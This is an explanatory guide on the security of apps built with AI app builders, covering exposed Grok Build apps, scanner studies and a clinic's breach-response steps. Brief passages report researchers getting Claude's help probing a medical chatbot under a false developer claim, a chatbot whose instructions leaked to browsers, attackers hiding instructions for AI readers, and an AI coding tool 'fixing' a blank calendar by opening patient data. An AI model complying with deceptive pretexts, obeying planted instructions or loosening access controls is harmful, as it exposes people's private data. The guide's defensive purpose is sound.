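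Closing an exposed app therefore protects its contents from then on, but its name may stay in the records permanently. A law firm that names an app "keller-divorce" reveals a client's legal matter even if nobody gets past the sign-in page. The clinic should give its app a generic name that doesn't identify patients.

### The open Grok apps

SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, released its app builder to subscribers to one plan on 28 July 2026 and to everyone on 19 August. By early November, Claroc had collected 43,601 app names. It tried 43,551 addresses and found 37,571 apps still online, of which 35,578 opened without sign-in and 1,993 required it.

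Of the live Grok apps Claroc tried, 94.7% were open. That figure doesn't cover all Grok apps, whose total number is unknown. The survey may have missed many private apps, because those that only their owners ever opened are probably less likely to appear in lookup records.

Claroc combined automated screening with manual review and estimated the totals from a sample. About one open app in ten (roughly 3,600) contained sensitive or internal information, and an estimated 650 to 800 held private data. Claroc also rated about 2% of the open apps, or around 710, as high or critical in severity. That number falls within the range for private data, so the two groups may largely overlap.

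The hospital material included a list of more than 3,500 employees of a hospital group and a briefing from an intensive care unit with a patient's laboratory results. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) also mentions firefighters' shift schedules and the names and email addresses of job applicants. Staff at SpaceXSI and at X had made 24 of the open apps. These included an onboarding plan for a salesperson that gave the addresses of internal systems, a sales map covering 594 customer accounts, and an advertising proposal to a US federal agency, marked confidential. Apps belonging to 30 other organisations, six of them in the Fortune 500, contained internal material. Claroc didn't name these organisations.

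These exposures were real, but there is no evidence of how many became breaches. Claroc says it didn't sign in to other people's apps, change their data or use any passwords it found. Nobody knows whether someone less careful found the exposed apps first.

Claroc sells security services for AI-built apps and advertises them at the end of its report, though KIberblick notes that Claroc explains its method openly. The timing of publication is easier to criticise. Claroc first contacted SpaceXSI on 8 November, reported 22 more staff apps on the 9th and published on the 10th, the same day it began writing to the other organisations. SpaceXSI took the 24 staff apps offline but not the rest, so some owners may have had no warning before the report made it public that apps like theirs were open.

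### The option that was already selected

SpaceXSI hadn't responded to Claroc's report by the time of publication, but it sent a statement to a journalist. The company pointed to the steps involved in publishing an app and said that apps stay private until their creators share them. It also said that its employees' accounts default to "Only you".

Claroc's objection still holds despite this reply, because a creator could complete every step without changing the preselected "Anyone with the link" option. But Claroc tested only one paid account, so other accounts may have a different default.

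xAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Build Mode* (2026), invited customers to publish an app "to a link anyone can open", so the company didn't hide what the link did. But the wording also suggests that xAI expected people to publish openly, which makes it harder to treat each open app as its owner's considered decision.

SpaceXSI points out that its employees get a safer default, but this suggests that the extra steps aren't enough protection. The company presumably chose that default because employees' apps may contain internal information, and a hospital's apps may contain internal information too.

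It isn't clear when the staff setting took effect. If it already applied when employees made the 24 apps, they must have changed it, and a better default wouldn't have prevented those exposures. If it came later, the open default may have led to them. Either way, people who work for the company that makes the tool left confidential documents open to strangers, so a clinic manager can't be relied on to do better.

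### Reconciling Red Access's figures

Red Access's survey covered apps and other items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and the web hosting service Netlify. Two news outlets interviewed Zvi and reported the number 5,000, but they gave different accounts of what it counted.

| Account | What the 5,000 are | How many exposed sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Items with sensitive corporate data, out of 380,000 public ones | About 5,000 |
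| WIRED | Apps with almost no security | About 40%, or roughly 2,000 |

Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) repeats the Axios version. SOFX's *RedAccess Finds 5,000 Vibe-Coded Apps Leaking Corporate and Medical Data* (2026) supports WIRED's version, reporting more than 5,000 apps with no sign-in and close to 2,000 that appeared to expose real private data.

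Red Access most likely started with 380,000 public items, picked out about 5,000 unprotected apps, and judged about 2,000 of those to contain sensitive data. Axios may have shortened this, or it may have counted any internal business document as sensitive. The 2,000 figure is safer to quote. The 380,000 figure is not a count of leaks, and many of those items were presumably ordinary websites.

On this reading, about 0.5% of the 380,000 items exposed sensitive data, compared with about 2% of the open Grok apps. These rates aren't a fair comparison of how careful users were, because Red Access counted other items as well as apps, it found them through search engines rather than lookup records, and each company used its own definition of sensitive data.

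WIRED also cautioned that some of the exposed data may not have been real. AI tools often fill a new app with invented customers or patients so the pages don't look empty, and an outsider can't always tell those records from genuine ones. Reporters confirmed some cases, including a shipping company's app, verified by Axios, that showed which vessels were going to which ports. But nobody has published a check of all 2,000, so the number of real exposures could be much lower.

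Zvi told WIRED that this was "one of the biggest events ever" of its kind. A count of apps can't establish that, because an app may hold the details of one person or a million. The first breach of Tea, a single app, exposed about 72,000 images.

### Is a public app the user's choice?

Replit and Base44 responded to Red Access much as SpaceXSI responded to Claroc, by saying that the choice was the owner's. They are right about most open apps, since people who make a game or a calculator usually want strangers to use it.

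The argument is weaker for apps that hold private data. To expose patients' records deliberately, an owner has to know that strangers can open the app and that the records are in it. The label "Anyone with the link" is accurate, but a beginner can easily read it as "anyone I send the link to". Few people outside computing know that lookup records exist. A manager may also share an empty booking page with a friend in March, then load the patient list in April without thinking about the link.

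The stronger argument against making apps open by default is that mistakes go unnoticed. If the owner wanted the app to be private, everything still seems to work, and nobody complains because only strangers could notice the mistake. By contrast, when an app starts as private and the owner wanted it open, the first friend who tries the link complains, and the owner fixes the setting in a few seconds.

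In Claroc's data, about one in 50 open Grok apps held private data (about 725 of 35,578). If every owner had needed one extra click to open an app, that would have meant roughly 50 extra clicks for each private app that the safer default might have protected. Perhaps half of the owners of private apps would have clicked anyway, which would raise the figure to about 100 clicks per protected app. That still seems worthwhile.

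Companies that make app builders have a reason to prefer public apps, since every published app advertises the tool that made it. xAI's *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026) promotes the product with customers' published apps, each with its own live link. A company that doesn't want "Only you" as the default could at least leave every option unselected, so that users have to choose who can open the app before they publish it.

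The clinic would still be responsible under the GDPR for an app that published patients' records, but the platform can prevent the same mistake for thousands of customers at once.

### Which defaults have changed

| Service | What it did when people shared something | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Build | Preselected "Anyone with the link" in Claroc's paid account | No general change known by 12 November 2026 |
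| Meta's Muse | Gave each shared conversation a discoverable address | Meta switched sharing off in October 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Preselected "Only me" for shared apps in Claroc's test | None needed |
| Lovable, for the code and conversation behind an app | Made every project on the free plan public in its early days | New projects private by default since late 2025, and in April 2026 Lovable said it was making older public ones private |
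| Lovable (for finished apps), Replit, Base44, Netlify | Left visibility to the owner | Unclear whether the defaults have changed since May 2026 |

Lovable's change doesn't restrict access to a finished app that the owner has published to everyone. ChatGPT's "Only me" setting shows that a private default is practical for a mass-market product.

The 24 staff apps and the 30 other organisations in Claroc's survey suggest that employees build many of these apps to solve a problem at work, often without telling anyone. Employers can act before the platforms do by listing the app builders their staff use and the apps they have published, with each app's owner and visibility setting. KIberblick repeats Claroc's advice to open each published app in a private browser window and try its sign-in with an outside account. Banning app builders would probably achieve less, because employees who ignored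 the ban would have a reason to hide their apps.

### The clinic's setting, and how to check it

While the manager is building the clinic's app, the right setting is "Only you". The app contains only invented patients at that stage, but an open link is easy to forget when the real records go in. When therapists and receptionists begin trying the app, the manager should switch to "Invited users" and invite each person by name, so that the manager can remove someone who leaves the clinic without affecting anyone else's access.

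Restricting access is harder for the 2,000 patients. The "Invited users" option may require each of them to open an account with the app builder, which is a lot to ask of someone who just wants an appointment. It would also give another company a list of the clinic's patients. The patients' sign-in page therefore probably has to be open to everyone, and the app's own checks have to protect everything behind it.

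The manager can keep the staff pages closed to the public by asking the AI to build two apps on the same database, one for patients and one for staff. Anyone can open the patient app, but strangers see only the sign-in and registration pages. The staff app, with the calendar and the therapists' notes, stays on "Invited users". Both apps use the same database rules, so the rules only need to be written once. If the app builder has no invitation setting, the notes shouldn't go into the app.

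To check the settings, the manager copies the address of each app and of a page inside the staff app, such as the calendar, then opens each address in a private browser window, which normally starts signed out. A phone that has never signed in to the clinic's accounts is a good second test.

| What appears in the private window | What it means |
|---|---|
| A refusal, or the app builder's own sign-in page | The app is closed to strangers, as the staff app should be |
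| The clinic's sign-in page | The app is open, and its own checks have to protect the data; this is right only for the patient app |
| An empty calendar | The page is open, and the data may or may not be |
| A patient's name, even for a moment before a sign-in box covers it | The browser has already received the data, so the app is exposed |

The manager shouldn't rely on the settings page alone, because it shows only what the owner selected. Popular AI recommends checking both the page and the data while signed out. If the calendar is empty, the manager should ask the AI what the page requested from the database and what the database sent back.

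Testing while signed out can't reveal that an app lets in anybody with a Google account, as one of Claroc's test apps did. The manager should also create a new account that nobody has invited, sign in with it and try the staff app again. The app should refuse this account in the same way it refused the private window.

The manager needs to repeat both checks after publishing each new version, because the publishing screen may show the choice again with the open link already selected. If a check fails while the app still holds only invented patients, the manager can change the setting, publish again and repeat the check before adding any real records.

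## Testing the app before real data goes in

Before the clinic's manager imports 2,000 real patient records, they can run five checks on a copy of the app that holds only invented ones. The checks take an afternoon and need no knowledge of code. They catch some of the worst flaws, but they can't detect data that the app sends to a visitor's browser without displaying it. The manager should run them only on the clinic's own app, because testing someone else's without permission is illegal in many countries.

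### Five checks with invented patients

The manager starts signed out, in a private browser window. The visibility check covered the main pages, so this time the manager also opens the addresses of one booking and one note. An app can require a login for its calendar but still show the page for a single appointment to anyone who has the address.

Next, the manager creates test accounts for at least two patients and two therapists, because with only one patient account they couldn't check whether patients can see each other's records.

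| Signed in as | Tries to open | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Test Patient 14 | Their own booking | The booking |
| Test Patient 15 | Patient 14's booking, from a copied link | A refusal |
| Test Therapist B | A note on Therapist B's patient | The note |
| Test Therapist A | The same note | A refusal |
| Test receptionist | The same note | A refusal |

Checking that the app allows permitted actions matters as much as checking that it refuses others, because an app that refuses everybody would pass every refusal test. The AI might then "fix" that app by letting everybody in. The manager should also try to change and cancel other people's bookings, because some apps stop users from reading other people's records but not from editing them.

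The third check repeats the test with an uninvited account, in the patient app as well. Anyone may register there, so a new account should see an empty list of bookings.

For the fourth check, the manager looks for exposed keys and unfinished work. The AI can list every secret key the app uses and where each one is stored. None should be in a file that reaches the browser. The manager can then search the project for "TODO" and "FIXME", which programmers use to mark unfinished work, and for phrases such as "for now" and "demo". In the audit of 200 live apps by Deng and colleagues, such phrases appeared in the comments beside the sign-in page with no password check and the fake encryption function. The manager can also try to sign in with a wrong password, which takes seconds and would have exposed the missing check on that sign-in page.

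The last check is for outside components with known flaws. App builders usually list these and offer to update them. On Replit, an update doesn't reach the live app until the owner publishes again, according to the documentation page *Project Security Center*. Updates can also break things, so the manager should repeat the account tests afterwards.

### What a modest review found in a medical chatbot

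An app can pass all five checks and still have serious security flaws. In *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, Madrid-García and Rujas (2026) examined a public chatbot that answers patients' questions about a disease. They don't identify the chatbot or say whether AI wrote its code, so the case doesn't show how safe AI-generated code is, but it does show what a modest review can find.

They first had Claude Opus 4.6, on an ordinary consumer subscription, explore the chatbot and suggest weaknesses. They then checked each suggestion by hand with Chrome's built-in developer tools, which show everything a page sends and receives, and kept only the weaknesses they could reproduce.

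The researchers could read the 1,000 most recent conversations without signing in, and these went back several months. The records contained patients' medical questions and the chatbot's replies, but no names or other direct identifiers. According to its published description, the chatbot stored no personal information or chat histories. The researchers told the developers in April 2026, and the chatbot went offline while the developers worked on it.

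When the researchers asked the chatbot for its internal instructions, it mostly deflected the question, but the application around it sent those instructions to the browser with every query. Someone who tested only the chatbot's answers would have missed the problem.

The manager's five checks would probably have missed it too, because nothing looked wrong on the page. To reduce this risk, the manager can ask the AI what data the server sends to each page, including data the page doesn't display, and have someone who knows the browser's developer tools check the answer.

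This case involved a single chatbot, so it can't show how common such exposures are. But Claude didn't refuse any of the researchers' requests, even though they had falsely claimed to be the chatbot's developers. An attacker can get the same help, so the clinic can't rely on a flaw being too obscure to find.

### What scanners find and what they can't know

Scanners such as Semgrep and CodeQL search code for patterns that are unsafe in any app. This works well for injection, where the mistake looks much the same everywhere. In tests reported in *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026), CodeQL caught practically every injection flaw in a set of Java programs, though it also flagged about half of the safe examples. Scanners are also well suited to finding leaked keys, components with published flaws and database tables without any rules, because they can recognise these without knowing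 what the app is for.

A scanner can miss a wrong permission because it can't determine who is supposed to have access. Duarte and colleagues give the example of a page that shows a signed-in customer any invoice whose number they supply. This is a serious flaw if each invoice belongs to one customer, but the same code would be correct in an app where coworkers share all their invoices.

To measure the problem, the researchers collected 30 publicly disclosed access-control flaws from 25 open-source projects. Neither CodeQL nor Semgrep found any of them.

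| Tool | Flaws found, out of 30 | Average reports per app | Reports that an AI checker confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 0 | 213 | Not measured |
| AI agent asked to look for flaws | 3 | 6 | 74% |
| Same AI model, made to check every route | 18 | 119 | 41% |
| ABSENTIA, the full method | 19 | 77 | 51% |

The agent working without guidance used an average of 59 of its 200 allowed steps, and in 24 of the 30 runs it declared itself finished. Most of the improvement came from making the AI work through a complete list of routes, the addresses at which an app accepts requests, such as the one that returns a booking. ABSENTIA also has the AI state the rule each route should enforce and describe a request that would break it, which cut the number of reports by a third.

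The apps in this test had a median of 151,000 lines of back-end code, while a typical vibe-coded app has about 8,000 lines in total, so an unguided agent might cover more of the clinic's app. The manager can still easily use the same method by having the AI list every route and database table and explain who can use each one and what stops everyone else, instead of asking it whether the app is secure.

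A beginner will struggle with the false alarms. A human security reviewer confirmed only 42% of a sample of ABSENTIA's reports, slightly fewer than the AI checker did. If the manager asked the AI to fix all 77 reported problems, about 40 of the changes would be unnecessary, and any of them could break a working protection.

The four combined AI audits that Deng and colleagues ran scored 95.7% on Juice Shop, but that figure covers every kind of flaw in a well-known training app, and the models had probably seen some of those flaws discussed. On the real apps, the audits took about 39 minutes of computing time per app, and later checks rejected more than four in ten of the distinct candidate flaws.

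For the clinic, whose biggest worry is permissions, ABSENTIA's 19 out of 30 (63%) is the better guide. In Deng and colleagues' audit, the apps with access-control flaws had between two and three each. An AI review with an independent 63% chance of catching each flaw would catch all three in an app only about a quarter of the time (0.63³). Newer models should do better. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 in place of its original model, ABSENTIA reported 22 of the 27 flaws whose routes were on the list, up from 19, though a difference that small could be chance.

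A smaller test supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran the free edition of Semgrep on four WordPress plugins with known flaws. Semgrep missed all four flaws but reported 19 other issues. An AI approach found three of the flaws, but its detection rate was at most 63%, so a single run could easily miss one.

AI assistance doesn't necessarily make human reviewers better at finding serious problems. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI assistance raised more minor issues but no additional severe ones. A reviewer of the clinic's app should therefore check who can read the notes before turning to a scanner's list.

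### The checks that Lovable and Replit run

Both companies scan an app before publication and offer deeper checks that the owner has to start.

| Check | How long it takes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable, automatic | 10 to 15 seconds | Missing or wide-open database rules, components with known flaws |
| Lovable, advanced | 2 to 4 minutes | All the code, including whether admin actions check the user's role |
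| Replit, before publishing | Not stated | Critical problems, as a supplement to a full scan |
| Replit, agent scan | Up to 15 minutes | All the code, including personal data that flows into logs |
| Replit, Level 3 | Not stated | All the code, plus a test of the running app from outside |

When Lovable (2026) announced the automatic scan in June, it said the scan doesn't look for logic flaws in an app's own code and recommended the deeper scan for anyone handling sensitive user data. The deeper scan is free, so the clinic has no financial reason to skip it.

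Replit's Level 3 test comes closest to the manager's own checks. According to Replit's *Black-box pen tests*, the test tries the app signed out and then as an invented user, and adds a second invented user when it needs to check whether one account can reach another's records. The documentation describes the signed-in test only for apps that use the sign-in service Clerk. An app with a different sign-in may get only the signed-out test, which doesn't check whether patients can see each other's bookings.

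An app can go live on Lovable or Replit even when the company's scan finds critical problems. Lovable lets owners publish anyway, and Replit publishes the app if its blocking setting is off. Both companies offer a setting that blocks publication until someone deals with the critical findings, and the manager should switch it on. A clean result doesn't prove much either, since Lovable's *Security view* explains that "No issues found" means only that the latest scan found nothing.

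Neither company's documentation gives a detection rate. Lovable announced that a feature for remembering owners' earlier decisions cut ignored findings by about 20%, but this measures how often owners dismissed a report, not how many flaws the scanner caught.

The other evidence is indirect. An earlier version of Lovable's scans either missed the flaws in the education app Lovable had promoted or found them but didn't lead to fixes. Crissy Field's survey can't show whether the current scans work, because many of the exposed sites it counted probably went live before the June change. Replit's *Agent security scans* describes a scan that uses Semgrep but first has an AI map the app's routes. That kind of mapping accounted for most of ABSENTIA's gain, so Replit's scan is probably much better than Semgrep alone, though nobody has published a test of it.

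Owners can give these tools some of the information they lack. Replit's agent scan has a field for extra context, and Lovable lets owners edit the notes that its scanner refers to. The manager should paste in the clinic's grid of who may see which table. Without it, the scanner can only infer whether receptionists may read the clinical notes.

### Which apps need a professional

A non-expert can reasonably release some apps after these checks, depending on what the app holds.

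| What the app holds | Example | What to do before real data goes in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anybody | A stretching timer | Check for keys and outdated components |
| Only the builder's own data | A private pain diary | Also confirm that a signed-out visitor and a new account get nothing |
| Ordinary details of a few people who know how the app was made | A staff rota | Run all five checks and the platform's deepest scan, and invite users by name |
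| Other people's health, biometric, identity or financial data, or confidential client information | Patient bookings, scans of driving licences, a tax office's portal | Get a professional security review |

An app with only names and email addresses also needs professional testing once it holds data on more people than the owner could phone in a day. A manager can tell 20 colleagues the same morning that their shifts have leaked, but an owner with 5,000 customers may not know who they all are.

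This rule is a judgement, because no study has compared apps released with and without a professional review. It extends Ong and colleagues' advice on medical tools to other sensitive data. Madrid-García and Rujas also want independent reviews before launch and periodically afterwards. Lovable suggests a professional review for apps that handle sensitive data.

Some small organisations can't afford a review and will go back to emailing spreadsheets, which also leak. But a spreadsheet on the clinic's computer isn't reachable from the whole internet, and the clinic could also use a commercial booking system. When comparing these options, the clinic should count a review as part of the cost of building the software.

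The reviewer should be a professional security tester. A friend who writes software isn't enough, as the professional programmers in Horstmann and colleagues' study showed. The reviewer needs the grid of permissions, the database policies, the server code and a test account for each role. Reading the code reveals different problems from testing the running app, so the clinic should ask for both, and for a second test after the AI makes the fixes.

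### The rule applied to the clinic

The manager can publish the staff rota after the five checks and a deep scan. The booking app needs a professional review even if the therapists' notes stay in a commercial records system, because the appointments are sensitive too. Keeping the notes out of the app still reduces the size of the review and the harm an undetected flaw could do.

Public prices for penetration tests (authorised mock attacks) are patchy and come from companies with something to sell. In an August 2026 post promoting its own cheaper alternative, Replit said that a test from an outside vendor "would cost thousands" and take weeks; the post's opening appears in API Evangelist's *Black-box pen tests on Replit* (2026). *The future of pentesting*, a page by the vendor Noscope, lists a plan at $2,500 a month, billed annually, for 12 tests a year on up to three apps. That is $30,000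 a year, or $2,500 a test, but the clinic couldn't buy a single test on that plan.

| Option | Approximate cost | Enough for the booking app? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's five checks | An afternoon | No |
| Lovable's advanced checks | Free | No |
| An ABSENTIA audit | A median of $44 per app in the study | No, because somebody has to judge the reports |
| A professional review | Probably a few thousand dollars, plus the cost of fixes | Yes, if it covers the code as well as the running app |

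A one-off $2,500 review would cost $1.25 per patient. If that is too much, the clinic should buy a booking system and keep the AI-built version as a prototype to show a vendor or developer what the clinic wants.

A review covers only the version the reviewer saw. If the manager later asks for a new button, the AI may rewrite a permission check while adding it. The clinic should keep a copy of the reviewed version. After a small change, the manager can repeat the five checks on the test copy before publishing. The reviewer should check any change to sign-in, permissions or the tables that hold patient data, and should also return whenever the app starts sending data to another company.

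## Responding when data has been exposed

A professional review covers only one version of the clinic's app, so a later change can still expose patients' records to strangers. The manager then has to act without knowing whether anyone viewed them. Some of the evidence may disappear within days, and under the GDPR the clinic may have only 72 hours to notify the regulator.

### How people misuse exposed data

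A criminal who has someone's name, birth date, address and ID scan can try to borrow money or open accounts as that person. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received more than 1.1 million reports of identity theft in 2024. Victims rarely know where the thief got their details, so these reports can't show how many cases began with an exposed app.

Taking over an account can be even easier if the app leaks the credentials it uses to identify people. For example, wiwi (2026) explains in *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* that anyone with one of the keys Moltbook exposed could post as the agent that key belonged to, without guessing a password.

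On 9 March 2026 a hacker posted what they said were 3.2 million user records from the calorie-tracking app Cal AI on a crime forum. According to the security vendor Kiteworks, the data included birth dates, timed meal logs and the four-digit PINs that people used to sign in. Researchers at the news site Cybernews reviewed the data and thought it was genuine. The app reportedly didn't limit sign-in attempts, so even someone without the leaked PINs could have tried all 10,000 combinations in under three hours at one guess a second. No public evidence shows that AI wrote Cal AI's code, although the hacker used the name "vibecodelegend".

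Exposed records also make scams more convincing. A stranger with the clinic's calendar could text the woman recovering from knee surgery, name her therapist, and send a link for paying a deposit to keep Tuesday's appointment. The link could lead to a fake page made with the same kind of tool as the clinic's app. Red Access found Lovable-hosted sites impersonating Bank of America, FedEx and other companies, according to index.vn's *vibe coding crisis about 5000 ai generated apps expose data online*, which retells WIRED's report.

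The best-known case of blackmail over health records involves Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company whose system predates AI app builders. An intruder copied the records of about 33,000 patients in 2018. In autumn 2020 a blackmailer demanded money from the company, published some patients' therapy notes, and then emailed patients to ask for €200 each in bitcoin. A Finnish court convicted a man in April 2024.

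A leaked key can cause harm in other systems. Someone with the clinic's messaging key could text patients from the clinic's account, and a payment key might let them issue refunds. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that attackers are hijacking the keys and accounts that programs use, because activity through them looks like normal business.

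Most surveys of AI-built apps found exposure without evidence of misuse. OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, still classes the Red Access findings as actual harm, on the grounds that exposure itself violates people's privacy. That view is reasonable, but the classification isn't evidence that anyone lost money or received a threat. A few months without signs of misuse don't show that the data is safe, either, since Vastaamo's patients heard from the blackmailer about two years after the theft.

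### Why there is less time to react

Obscure apps used to have some protection because searching for weak ones took effort. On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials were then pointing mainly to the number of flaws software makers were finding, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting those flaws.

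Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers use agentic frameworks, programs that let an AI agent run security-testing tools largely on its own. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that, according to the agency, these frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn at once from failures and cost little to run. The NCSC says they exploit only familiar weaknesses, but a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes".

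The FBI followed with a notice on 5 December, dating such campaigns to at least October. The notice uses "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order requires the term (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). It centres on ARTEX, an open-source testing tool that attackers abused within weeks of its release in July. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. Some of these panels belong to researchers, and about 90% first appeared after GitHub removed the tool on 8 October.

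These warnings are about governments and critical infrastructure, and the FBI gives no number of incidents. People still choose the targets. Neither agency's warning is evidence that attackers are searching vibe-coded booking apps for faults. But if a search takes almost no effort, even a clinic with 2,000 patients becomes a worthwhile target, so it would be unwise to count on a fault staying unnoticed until Monday.

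The FBI recommends that organisations automatically cancel stolen access keys and isolate affected machines before a person reviews the case. A clinic without technical staff probably can't do this. It can write a one-page plan that says where to shut down the app, how to cut off the database and whom to call, and keep a printed copy at reception. It can also follow the FBI's advice to use keys that expire quickly and allow only one task, wherever its service providers offer them.

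### Six steps, with the repair last

| Step | What the clinic does | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Close access | Sets both apps to "Only you" and withdraws browsers' access to every database table | Deleting the project, which may delete the evidence too |
| Preserve logs | Downloads the request logs and copies the database rules as they stand | Leaving it until after the weekend |
| Replace keys | Cancels every secret key outsiders could have read, and signs everyone out | Replacing only the publishable key |
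| Establish what was readable, and by whom | Recreates the fault in the test copy and compares it with the logs | Treating "no complaints" as "no access" |
| Notify | Tells the regulator and the patients where the law requires it | Waiting for complete answers |
| Fix the cause | Corrects the rule, tests it and looks for the same mistake elsewhere | Reopening after a single successful test |

Withdrawing access to the tables stops the exposure and leaves the faulty rule in place. That rule is the best record of what strangers could read, and the AI may rewrite it if it is asked to fix the fault first, which is what many people would ask. Online bookings stop for a while, but the receptionist can take them by phone.

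If someone is misusing a key at that moment, cancelling it becomes part of the first step. The payment and messaging companies keep their own records of how each key was used, so the clinic should also ask for those.

For the fourth step, the manager loads the old rules into the test copy, which holds only invented patients, and tries to read and edit each table, first while signed out and then from an uninvited account. This shows which fields strangers could read and whether they could also change them. If strangers could change fields, the clinic has to compare the live records with a backup from before the fault, because a therapist might rely on an altered note.

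The real logs, like the real records, should stay out of the coding tool. The logs can also contain text the attacker wrote. The FBI warns that attackers hide instructions in material they expect an AI system to read, and says such a system shouldn't be able to change records without a person's approval.

When repairing the app, the manager should first fix the problems that lay between the internet and the patients' records, even if a scanner rates another problem as more severe. The FBI advises this because AI-driven attacks often combine several small mistakes to reach something valuable.

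### What the logs can't tell the clinic

A hosting company's request log usually shows the time of each request, the internet address it came from, and what was requested. Many services delete these logs after a few days, and the cheapest plans may keep them for only one day, but an exposure can last far longer.

Suppose the clinic's contact details were open for 35 days and the log covers only the last seven. The manager has no information about the other 28, and the clinic's own access log doesn't fill the gap because it misses anyone who queries the database directly. "We found no evidence of access" would be true even if a hundred people had copied the table in the first week.

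An honest statement gives the period the logs cover, for example "We have found no unexplained access since 25 February. We have no records from before that date, so we can't rule out earlier unexplained access."

US health rules put the burden of resolving this uncertainty on the organisation. HIPAA presumes that an improper disclosure is a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the data was compromised. One factor in that assessment is whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the data. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers many health apps outside HIPAA, treats unauthorised access as acquisition unless the company has reliable evidence to the contrary. Under either rule, an organisation without logs will struggle to justify not notifying people.

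### Whom to tell, and by when

| Rule | Whom the organisation must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | The data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely; the people themselves if the risk is high | 72 hours after becoming aware for the authority; "without undue delay" for the people |
| HIPAA | Patients, the US health department and, if more than 500 residents of one state are affected, the news media | No later than 60 days after discovery; for breaches affecting fewer than 500 people, the department can hear after the end of the year |
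| FTC Health Breach Notification Rule | Users, the FTC and, if at least 500 residents of one state are affected, the news media | No later than 60 days after discovery; the FTC can hear of smaller breaches after the end of the year |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | The FTC, if the event involves at least 500 consumers | 30 days after discovery |
| California | Affected residents, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | 30 days after discovery for residents; 15 days after that notice for the attorney general |

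Both health rules require notice without unreasonable delay, and 60 days is the outer limit. A clinic that has established the facts after a week shouldn't wait until the deadline.

California's 30-day notification deadline took effect on 1 January 2026. Every US state has its own breach law, and the deadlines and the kinds of data covered differ, so a developer may have to check the rules in each state where an app has users. The EU deadline is still 72 hours, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend it to 96 and to require a report to the authority only when the risk is high.

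It is a matter of judgement whether an open app counts as a breach under the GDPR when nobody is known to have looked at the data. KIberblick says that exposed personal data may be reportable, depending on the circumstances, and advises leaving the assessment to a data protection officer. A researcher's report often settles whether there was a breach, because a researcher who opened a patient's record had unauthorised access to it. The risk from that one person may be low, but the clinic should still report the breach if it involves health data and there are no complete logs.

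The GDPR allows an organisation to send its report in stages, so it can meet the deadline even if some information is still missing. The organisation must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it decides not to report. In the German state of Lower Saxony, breach reports have risen by 58%, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *Datenschutzvorfälle*. This could reflect more breaches or more organisations knowing they have to report them.

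The message to patients should explain in plain language the likely consequences, what the clinic has done and whom to contact. It shouldn't contain a link, because scammers imitate breach notices, and patients who know that the clinic never sends links can recognise the fakes.

### One exposure at the clinic, day by day

Suppose the fictional clinic is in the EU. After the professional review, the manager complains that the calendar is blank, and the AI fixes this by adding a rule that lets anyone read the appointments and contact details. The notes stay private because they have their own access rule and encryption.

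| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Thursday 28 January | The AI adds the loose rule. The calendar works, and nobody notices anything wrong. |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | A researcher emails the clinic to say that they read three patients' appointments without signing in. |
| 09:40 | The manager opens the app in a private window and sees a patient's name. To be safe, the manager counts the 72 hours from the email, so they end on Sunday at 09:00. |
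| 09:50 | The manager closes both apps and withdraws browsers' access to the tables. Reception takes bookings by phone. |
| 10:15 | The manager downloads the request logs, which go back only to 25 February, and copies the database rules. |
| 11:00 | The manager signs everyone out and replaces the payment and messaging keys, although neither open table held any. |
| Friday 5 March, morning | In the test copy, a signed-out visitor can read names, birth dates, phone numbers and appointments but can't change them. The logs show the researcher's requests and no other unexplained ones. |
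| Friday, 15:00 | The clinic sends the authority a first report, 42 hours before the deadline, and says that it has no logs for the first four weeks. |
| Saturday 6 March | The clinic texts all 2,000 patients. The text doesn't mention anyone's treatment. |
| Monday 8 to Tuesday 16 March | The manager has the AI remove the loose rule in the test copy and repeats the five checks. The reviewer then examines every rule on every table. |
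| Wednesday 17 March | The clinic reopens the app and sends the authority the remaining details. |

If the clinic were in the US and covered by HIPAA, it would have to tell patients by 3 May at the latest, or by 3 April under California law. The work in the first two days would be the same, since logs would disappear just as quickly.

This manager was lucky in one respect. If the email had gone to an address that nobody reads, the exposure would have continued.

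### When a stranger reports a problem

Anyone who runs an app that holds other people's data should put a contact address on its sign-in page and make sure somebody checks for messages every working day. When someone reports exposed data, the operator's first reply can be two sentences, but it should go out the same day. It should thank the sender and ask what they opened, when, from which IP address, and whether they kept copies. The IP address lets the operator separate the sender's requests from everyone else's. The operator should then ask the sender to delete any copies and confirm the deletion in writing.

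Some emails claiming that data has been exposed are scams. The manager can check the claim by visiting the app in a private browser window, without opening any link or attachment in the email. A demand for money in return for silence is extortion, and the clinic should report it to the police. Someone who reports a fault and asks for nothing may still have broken the law by looking, but threatening them with legal action will mostly discourage others from reporting faults.

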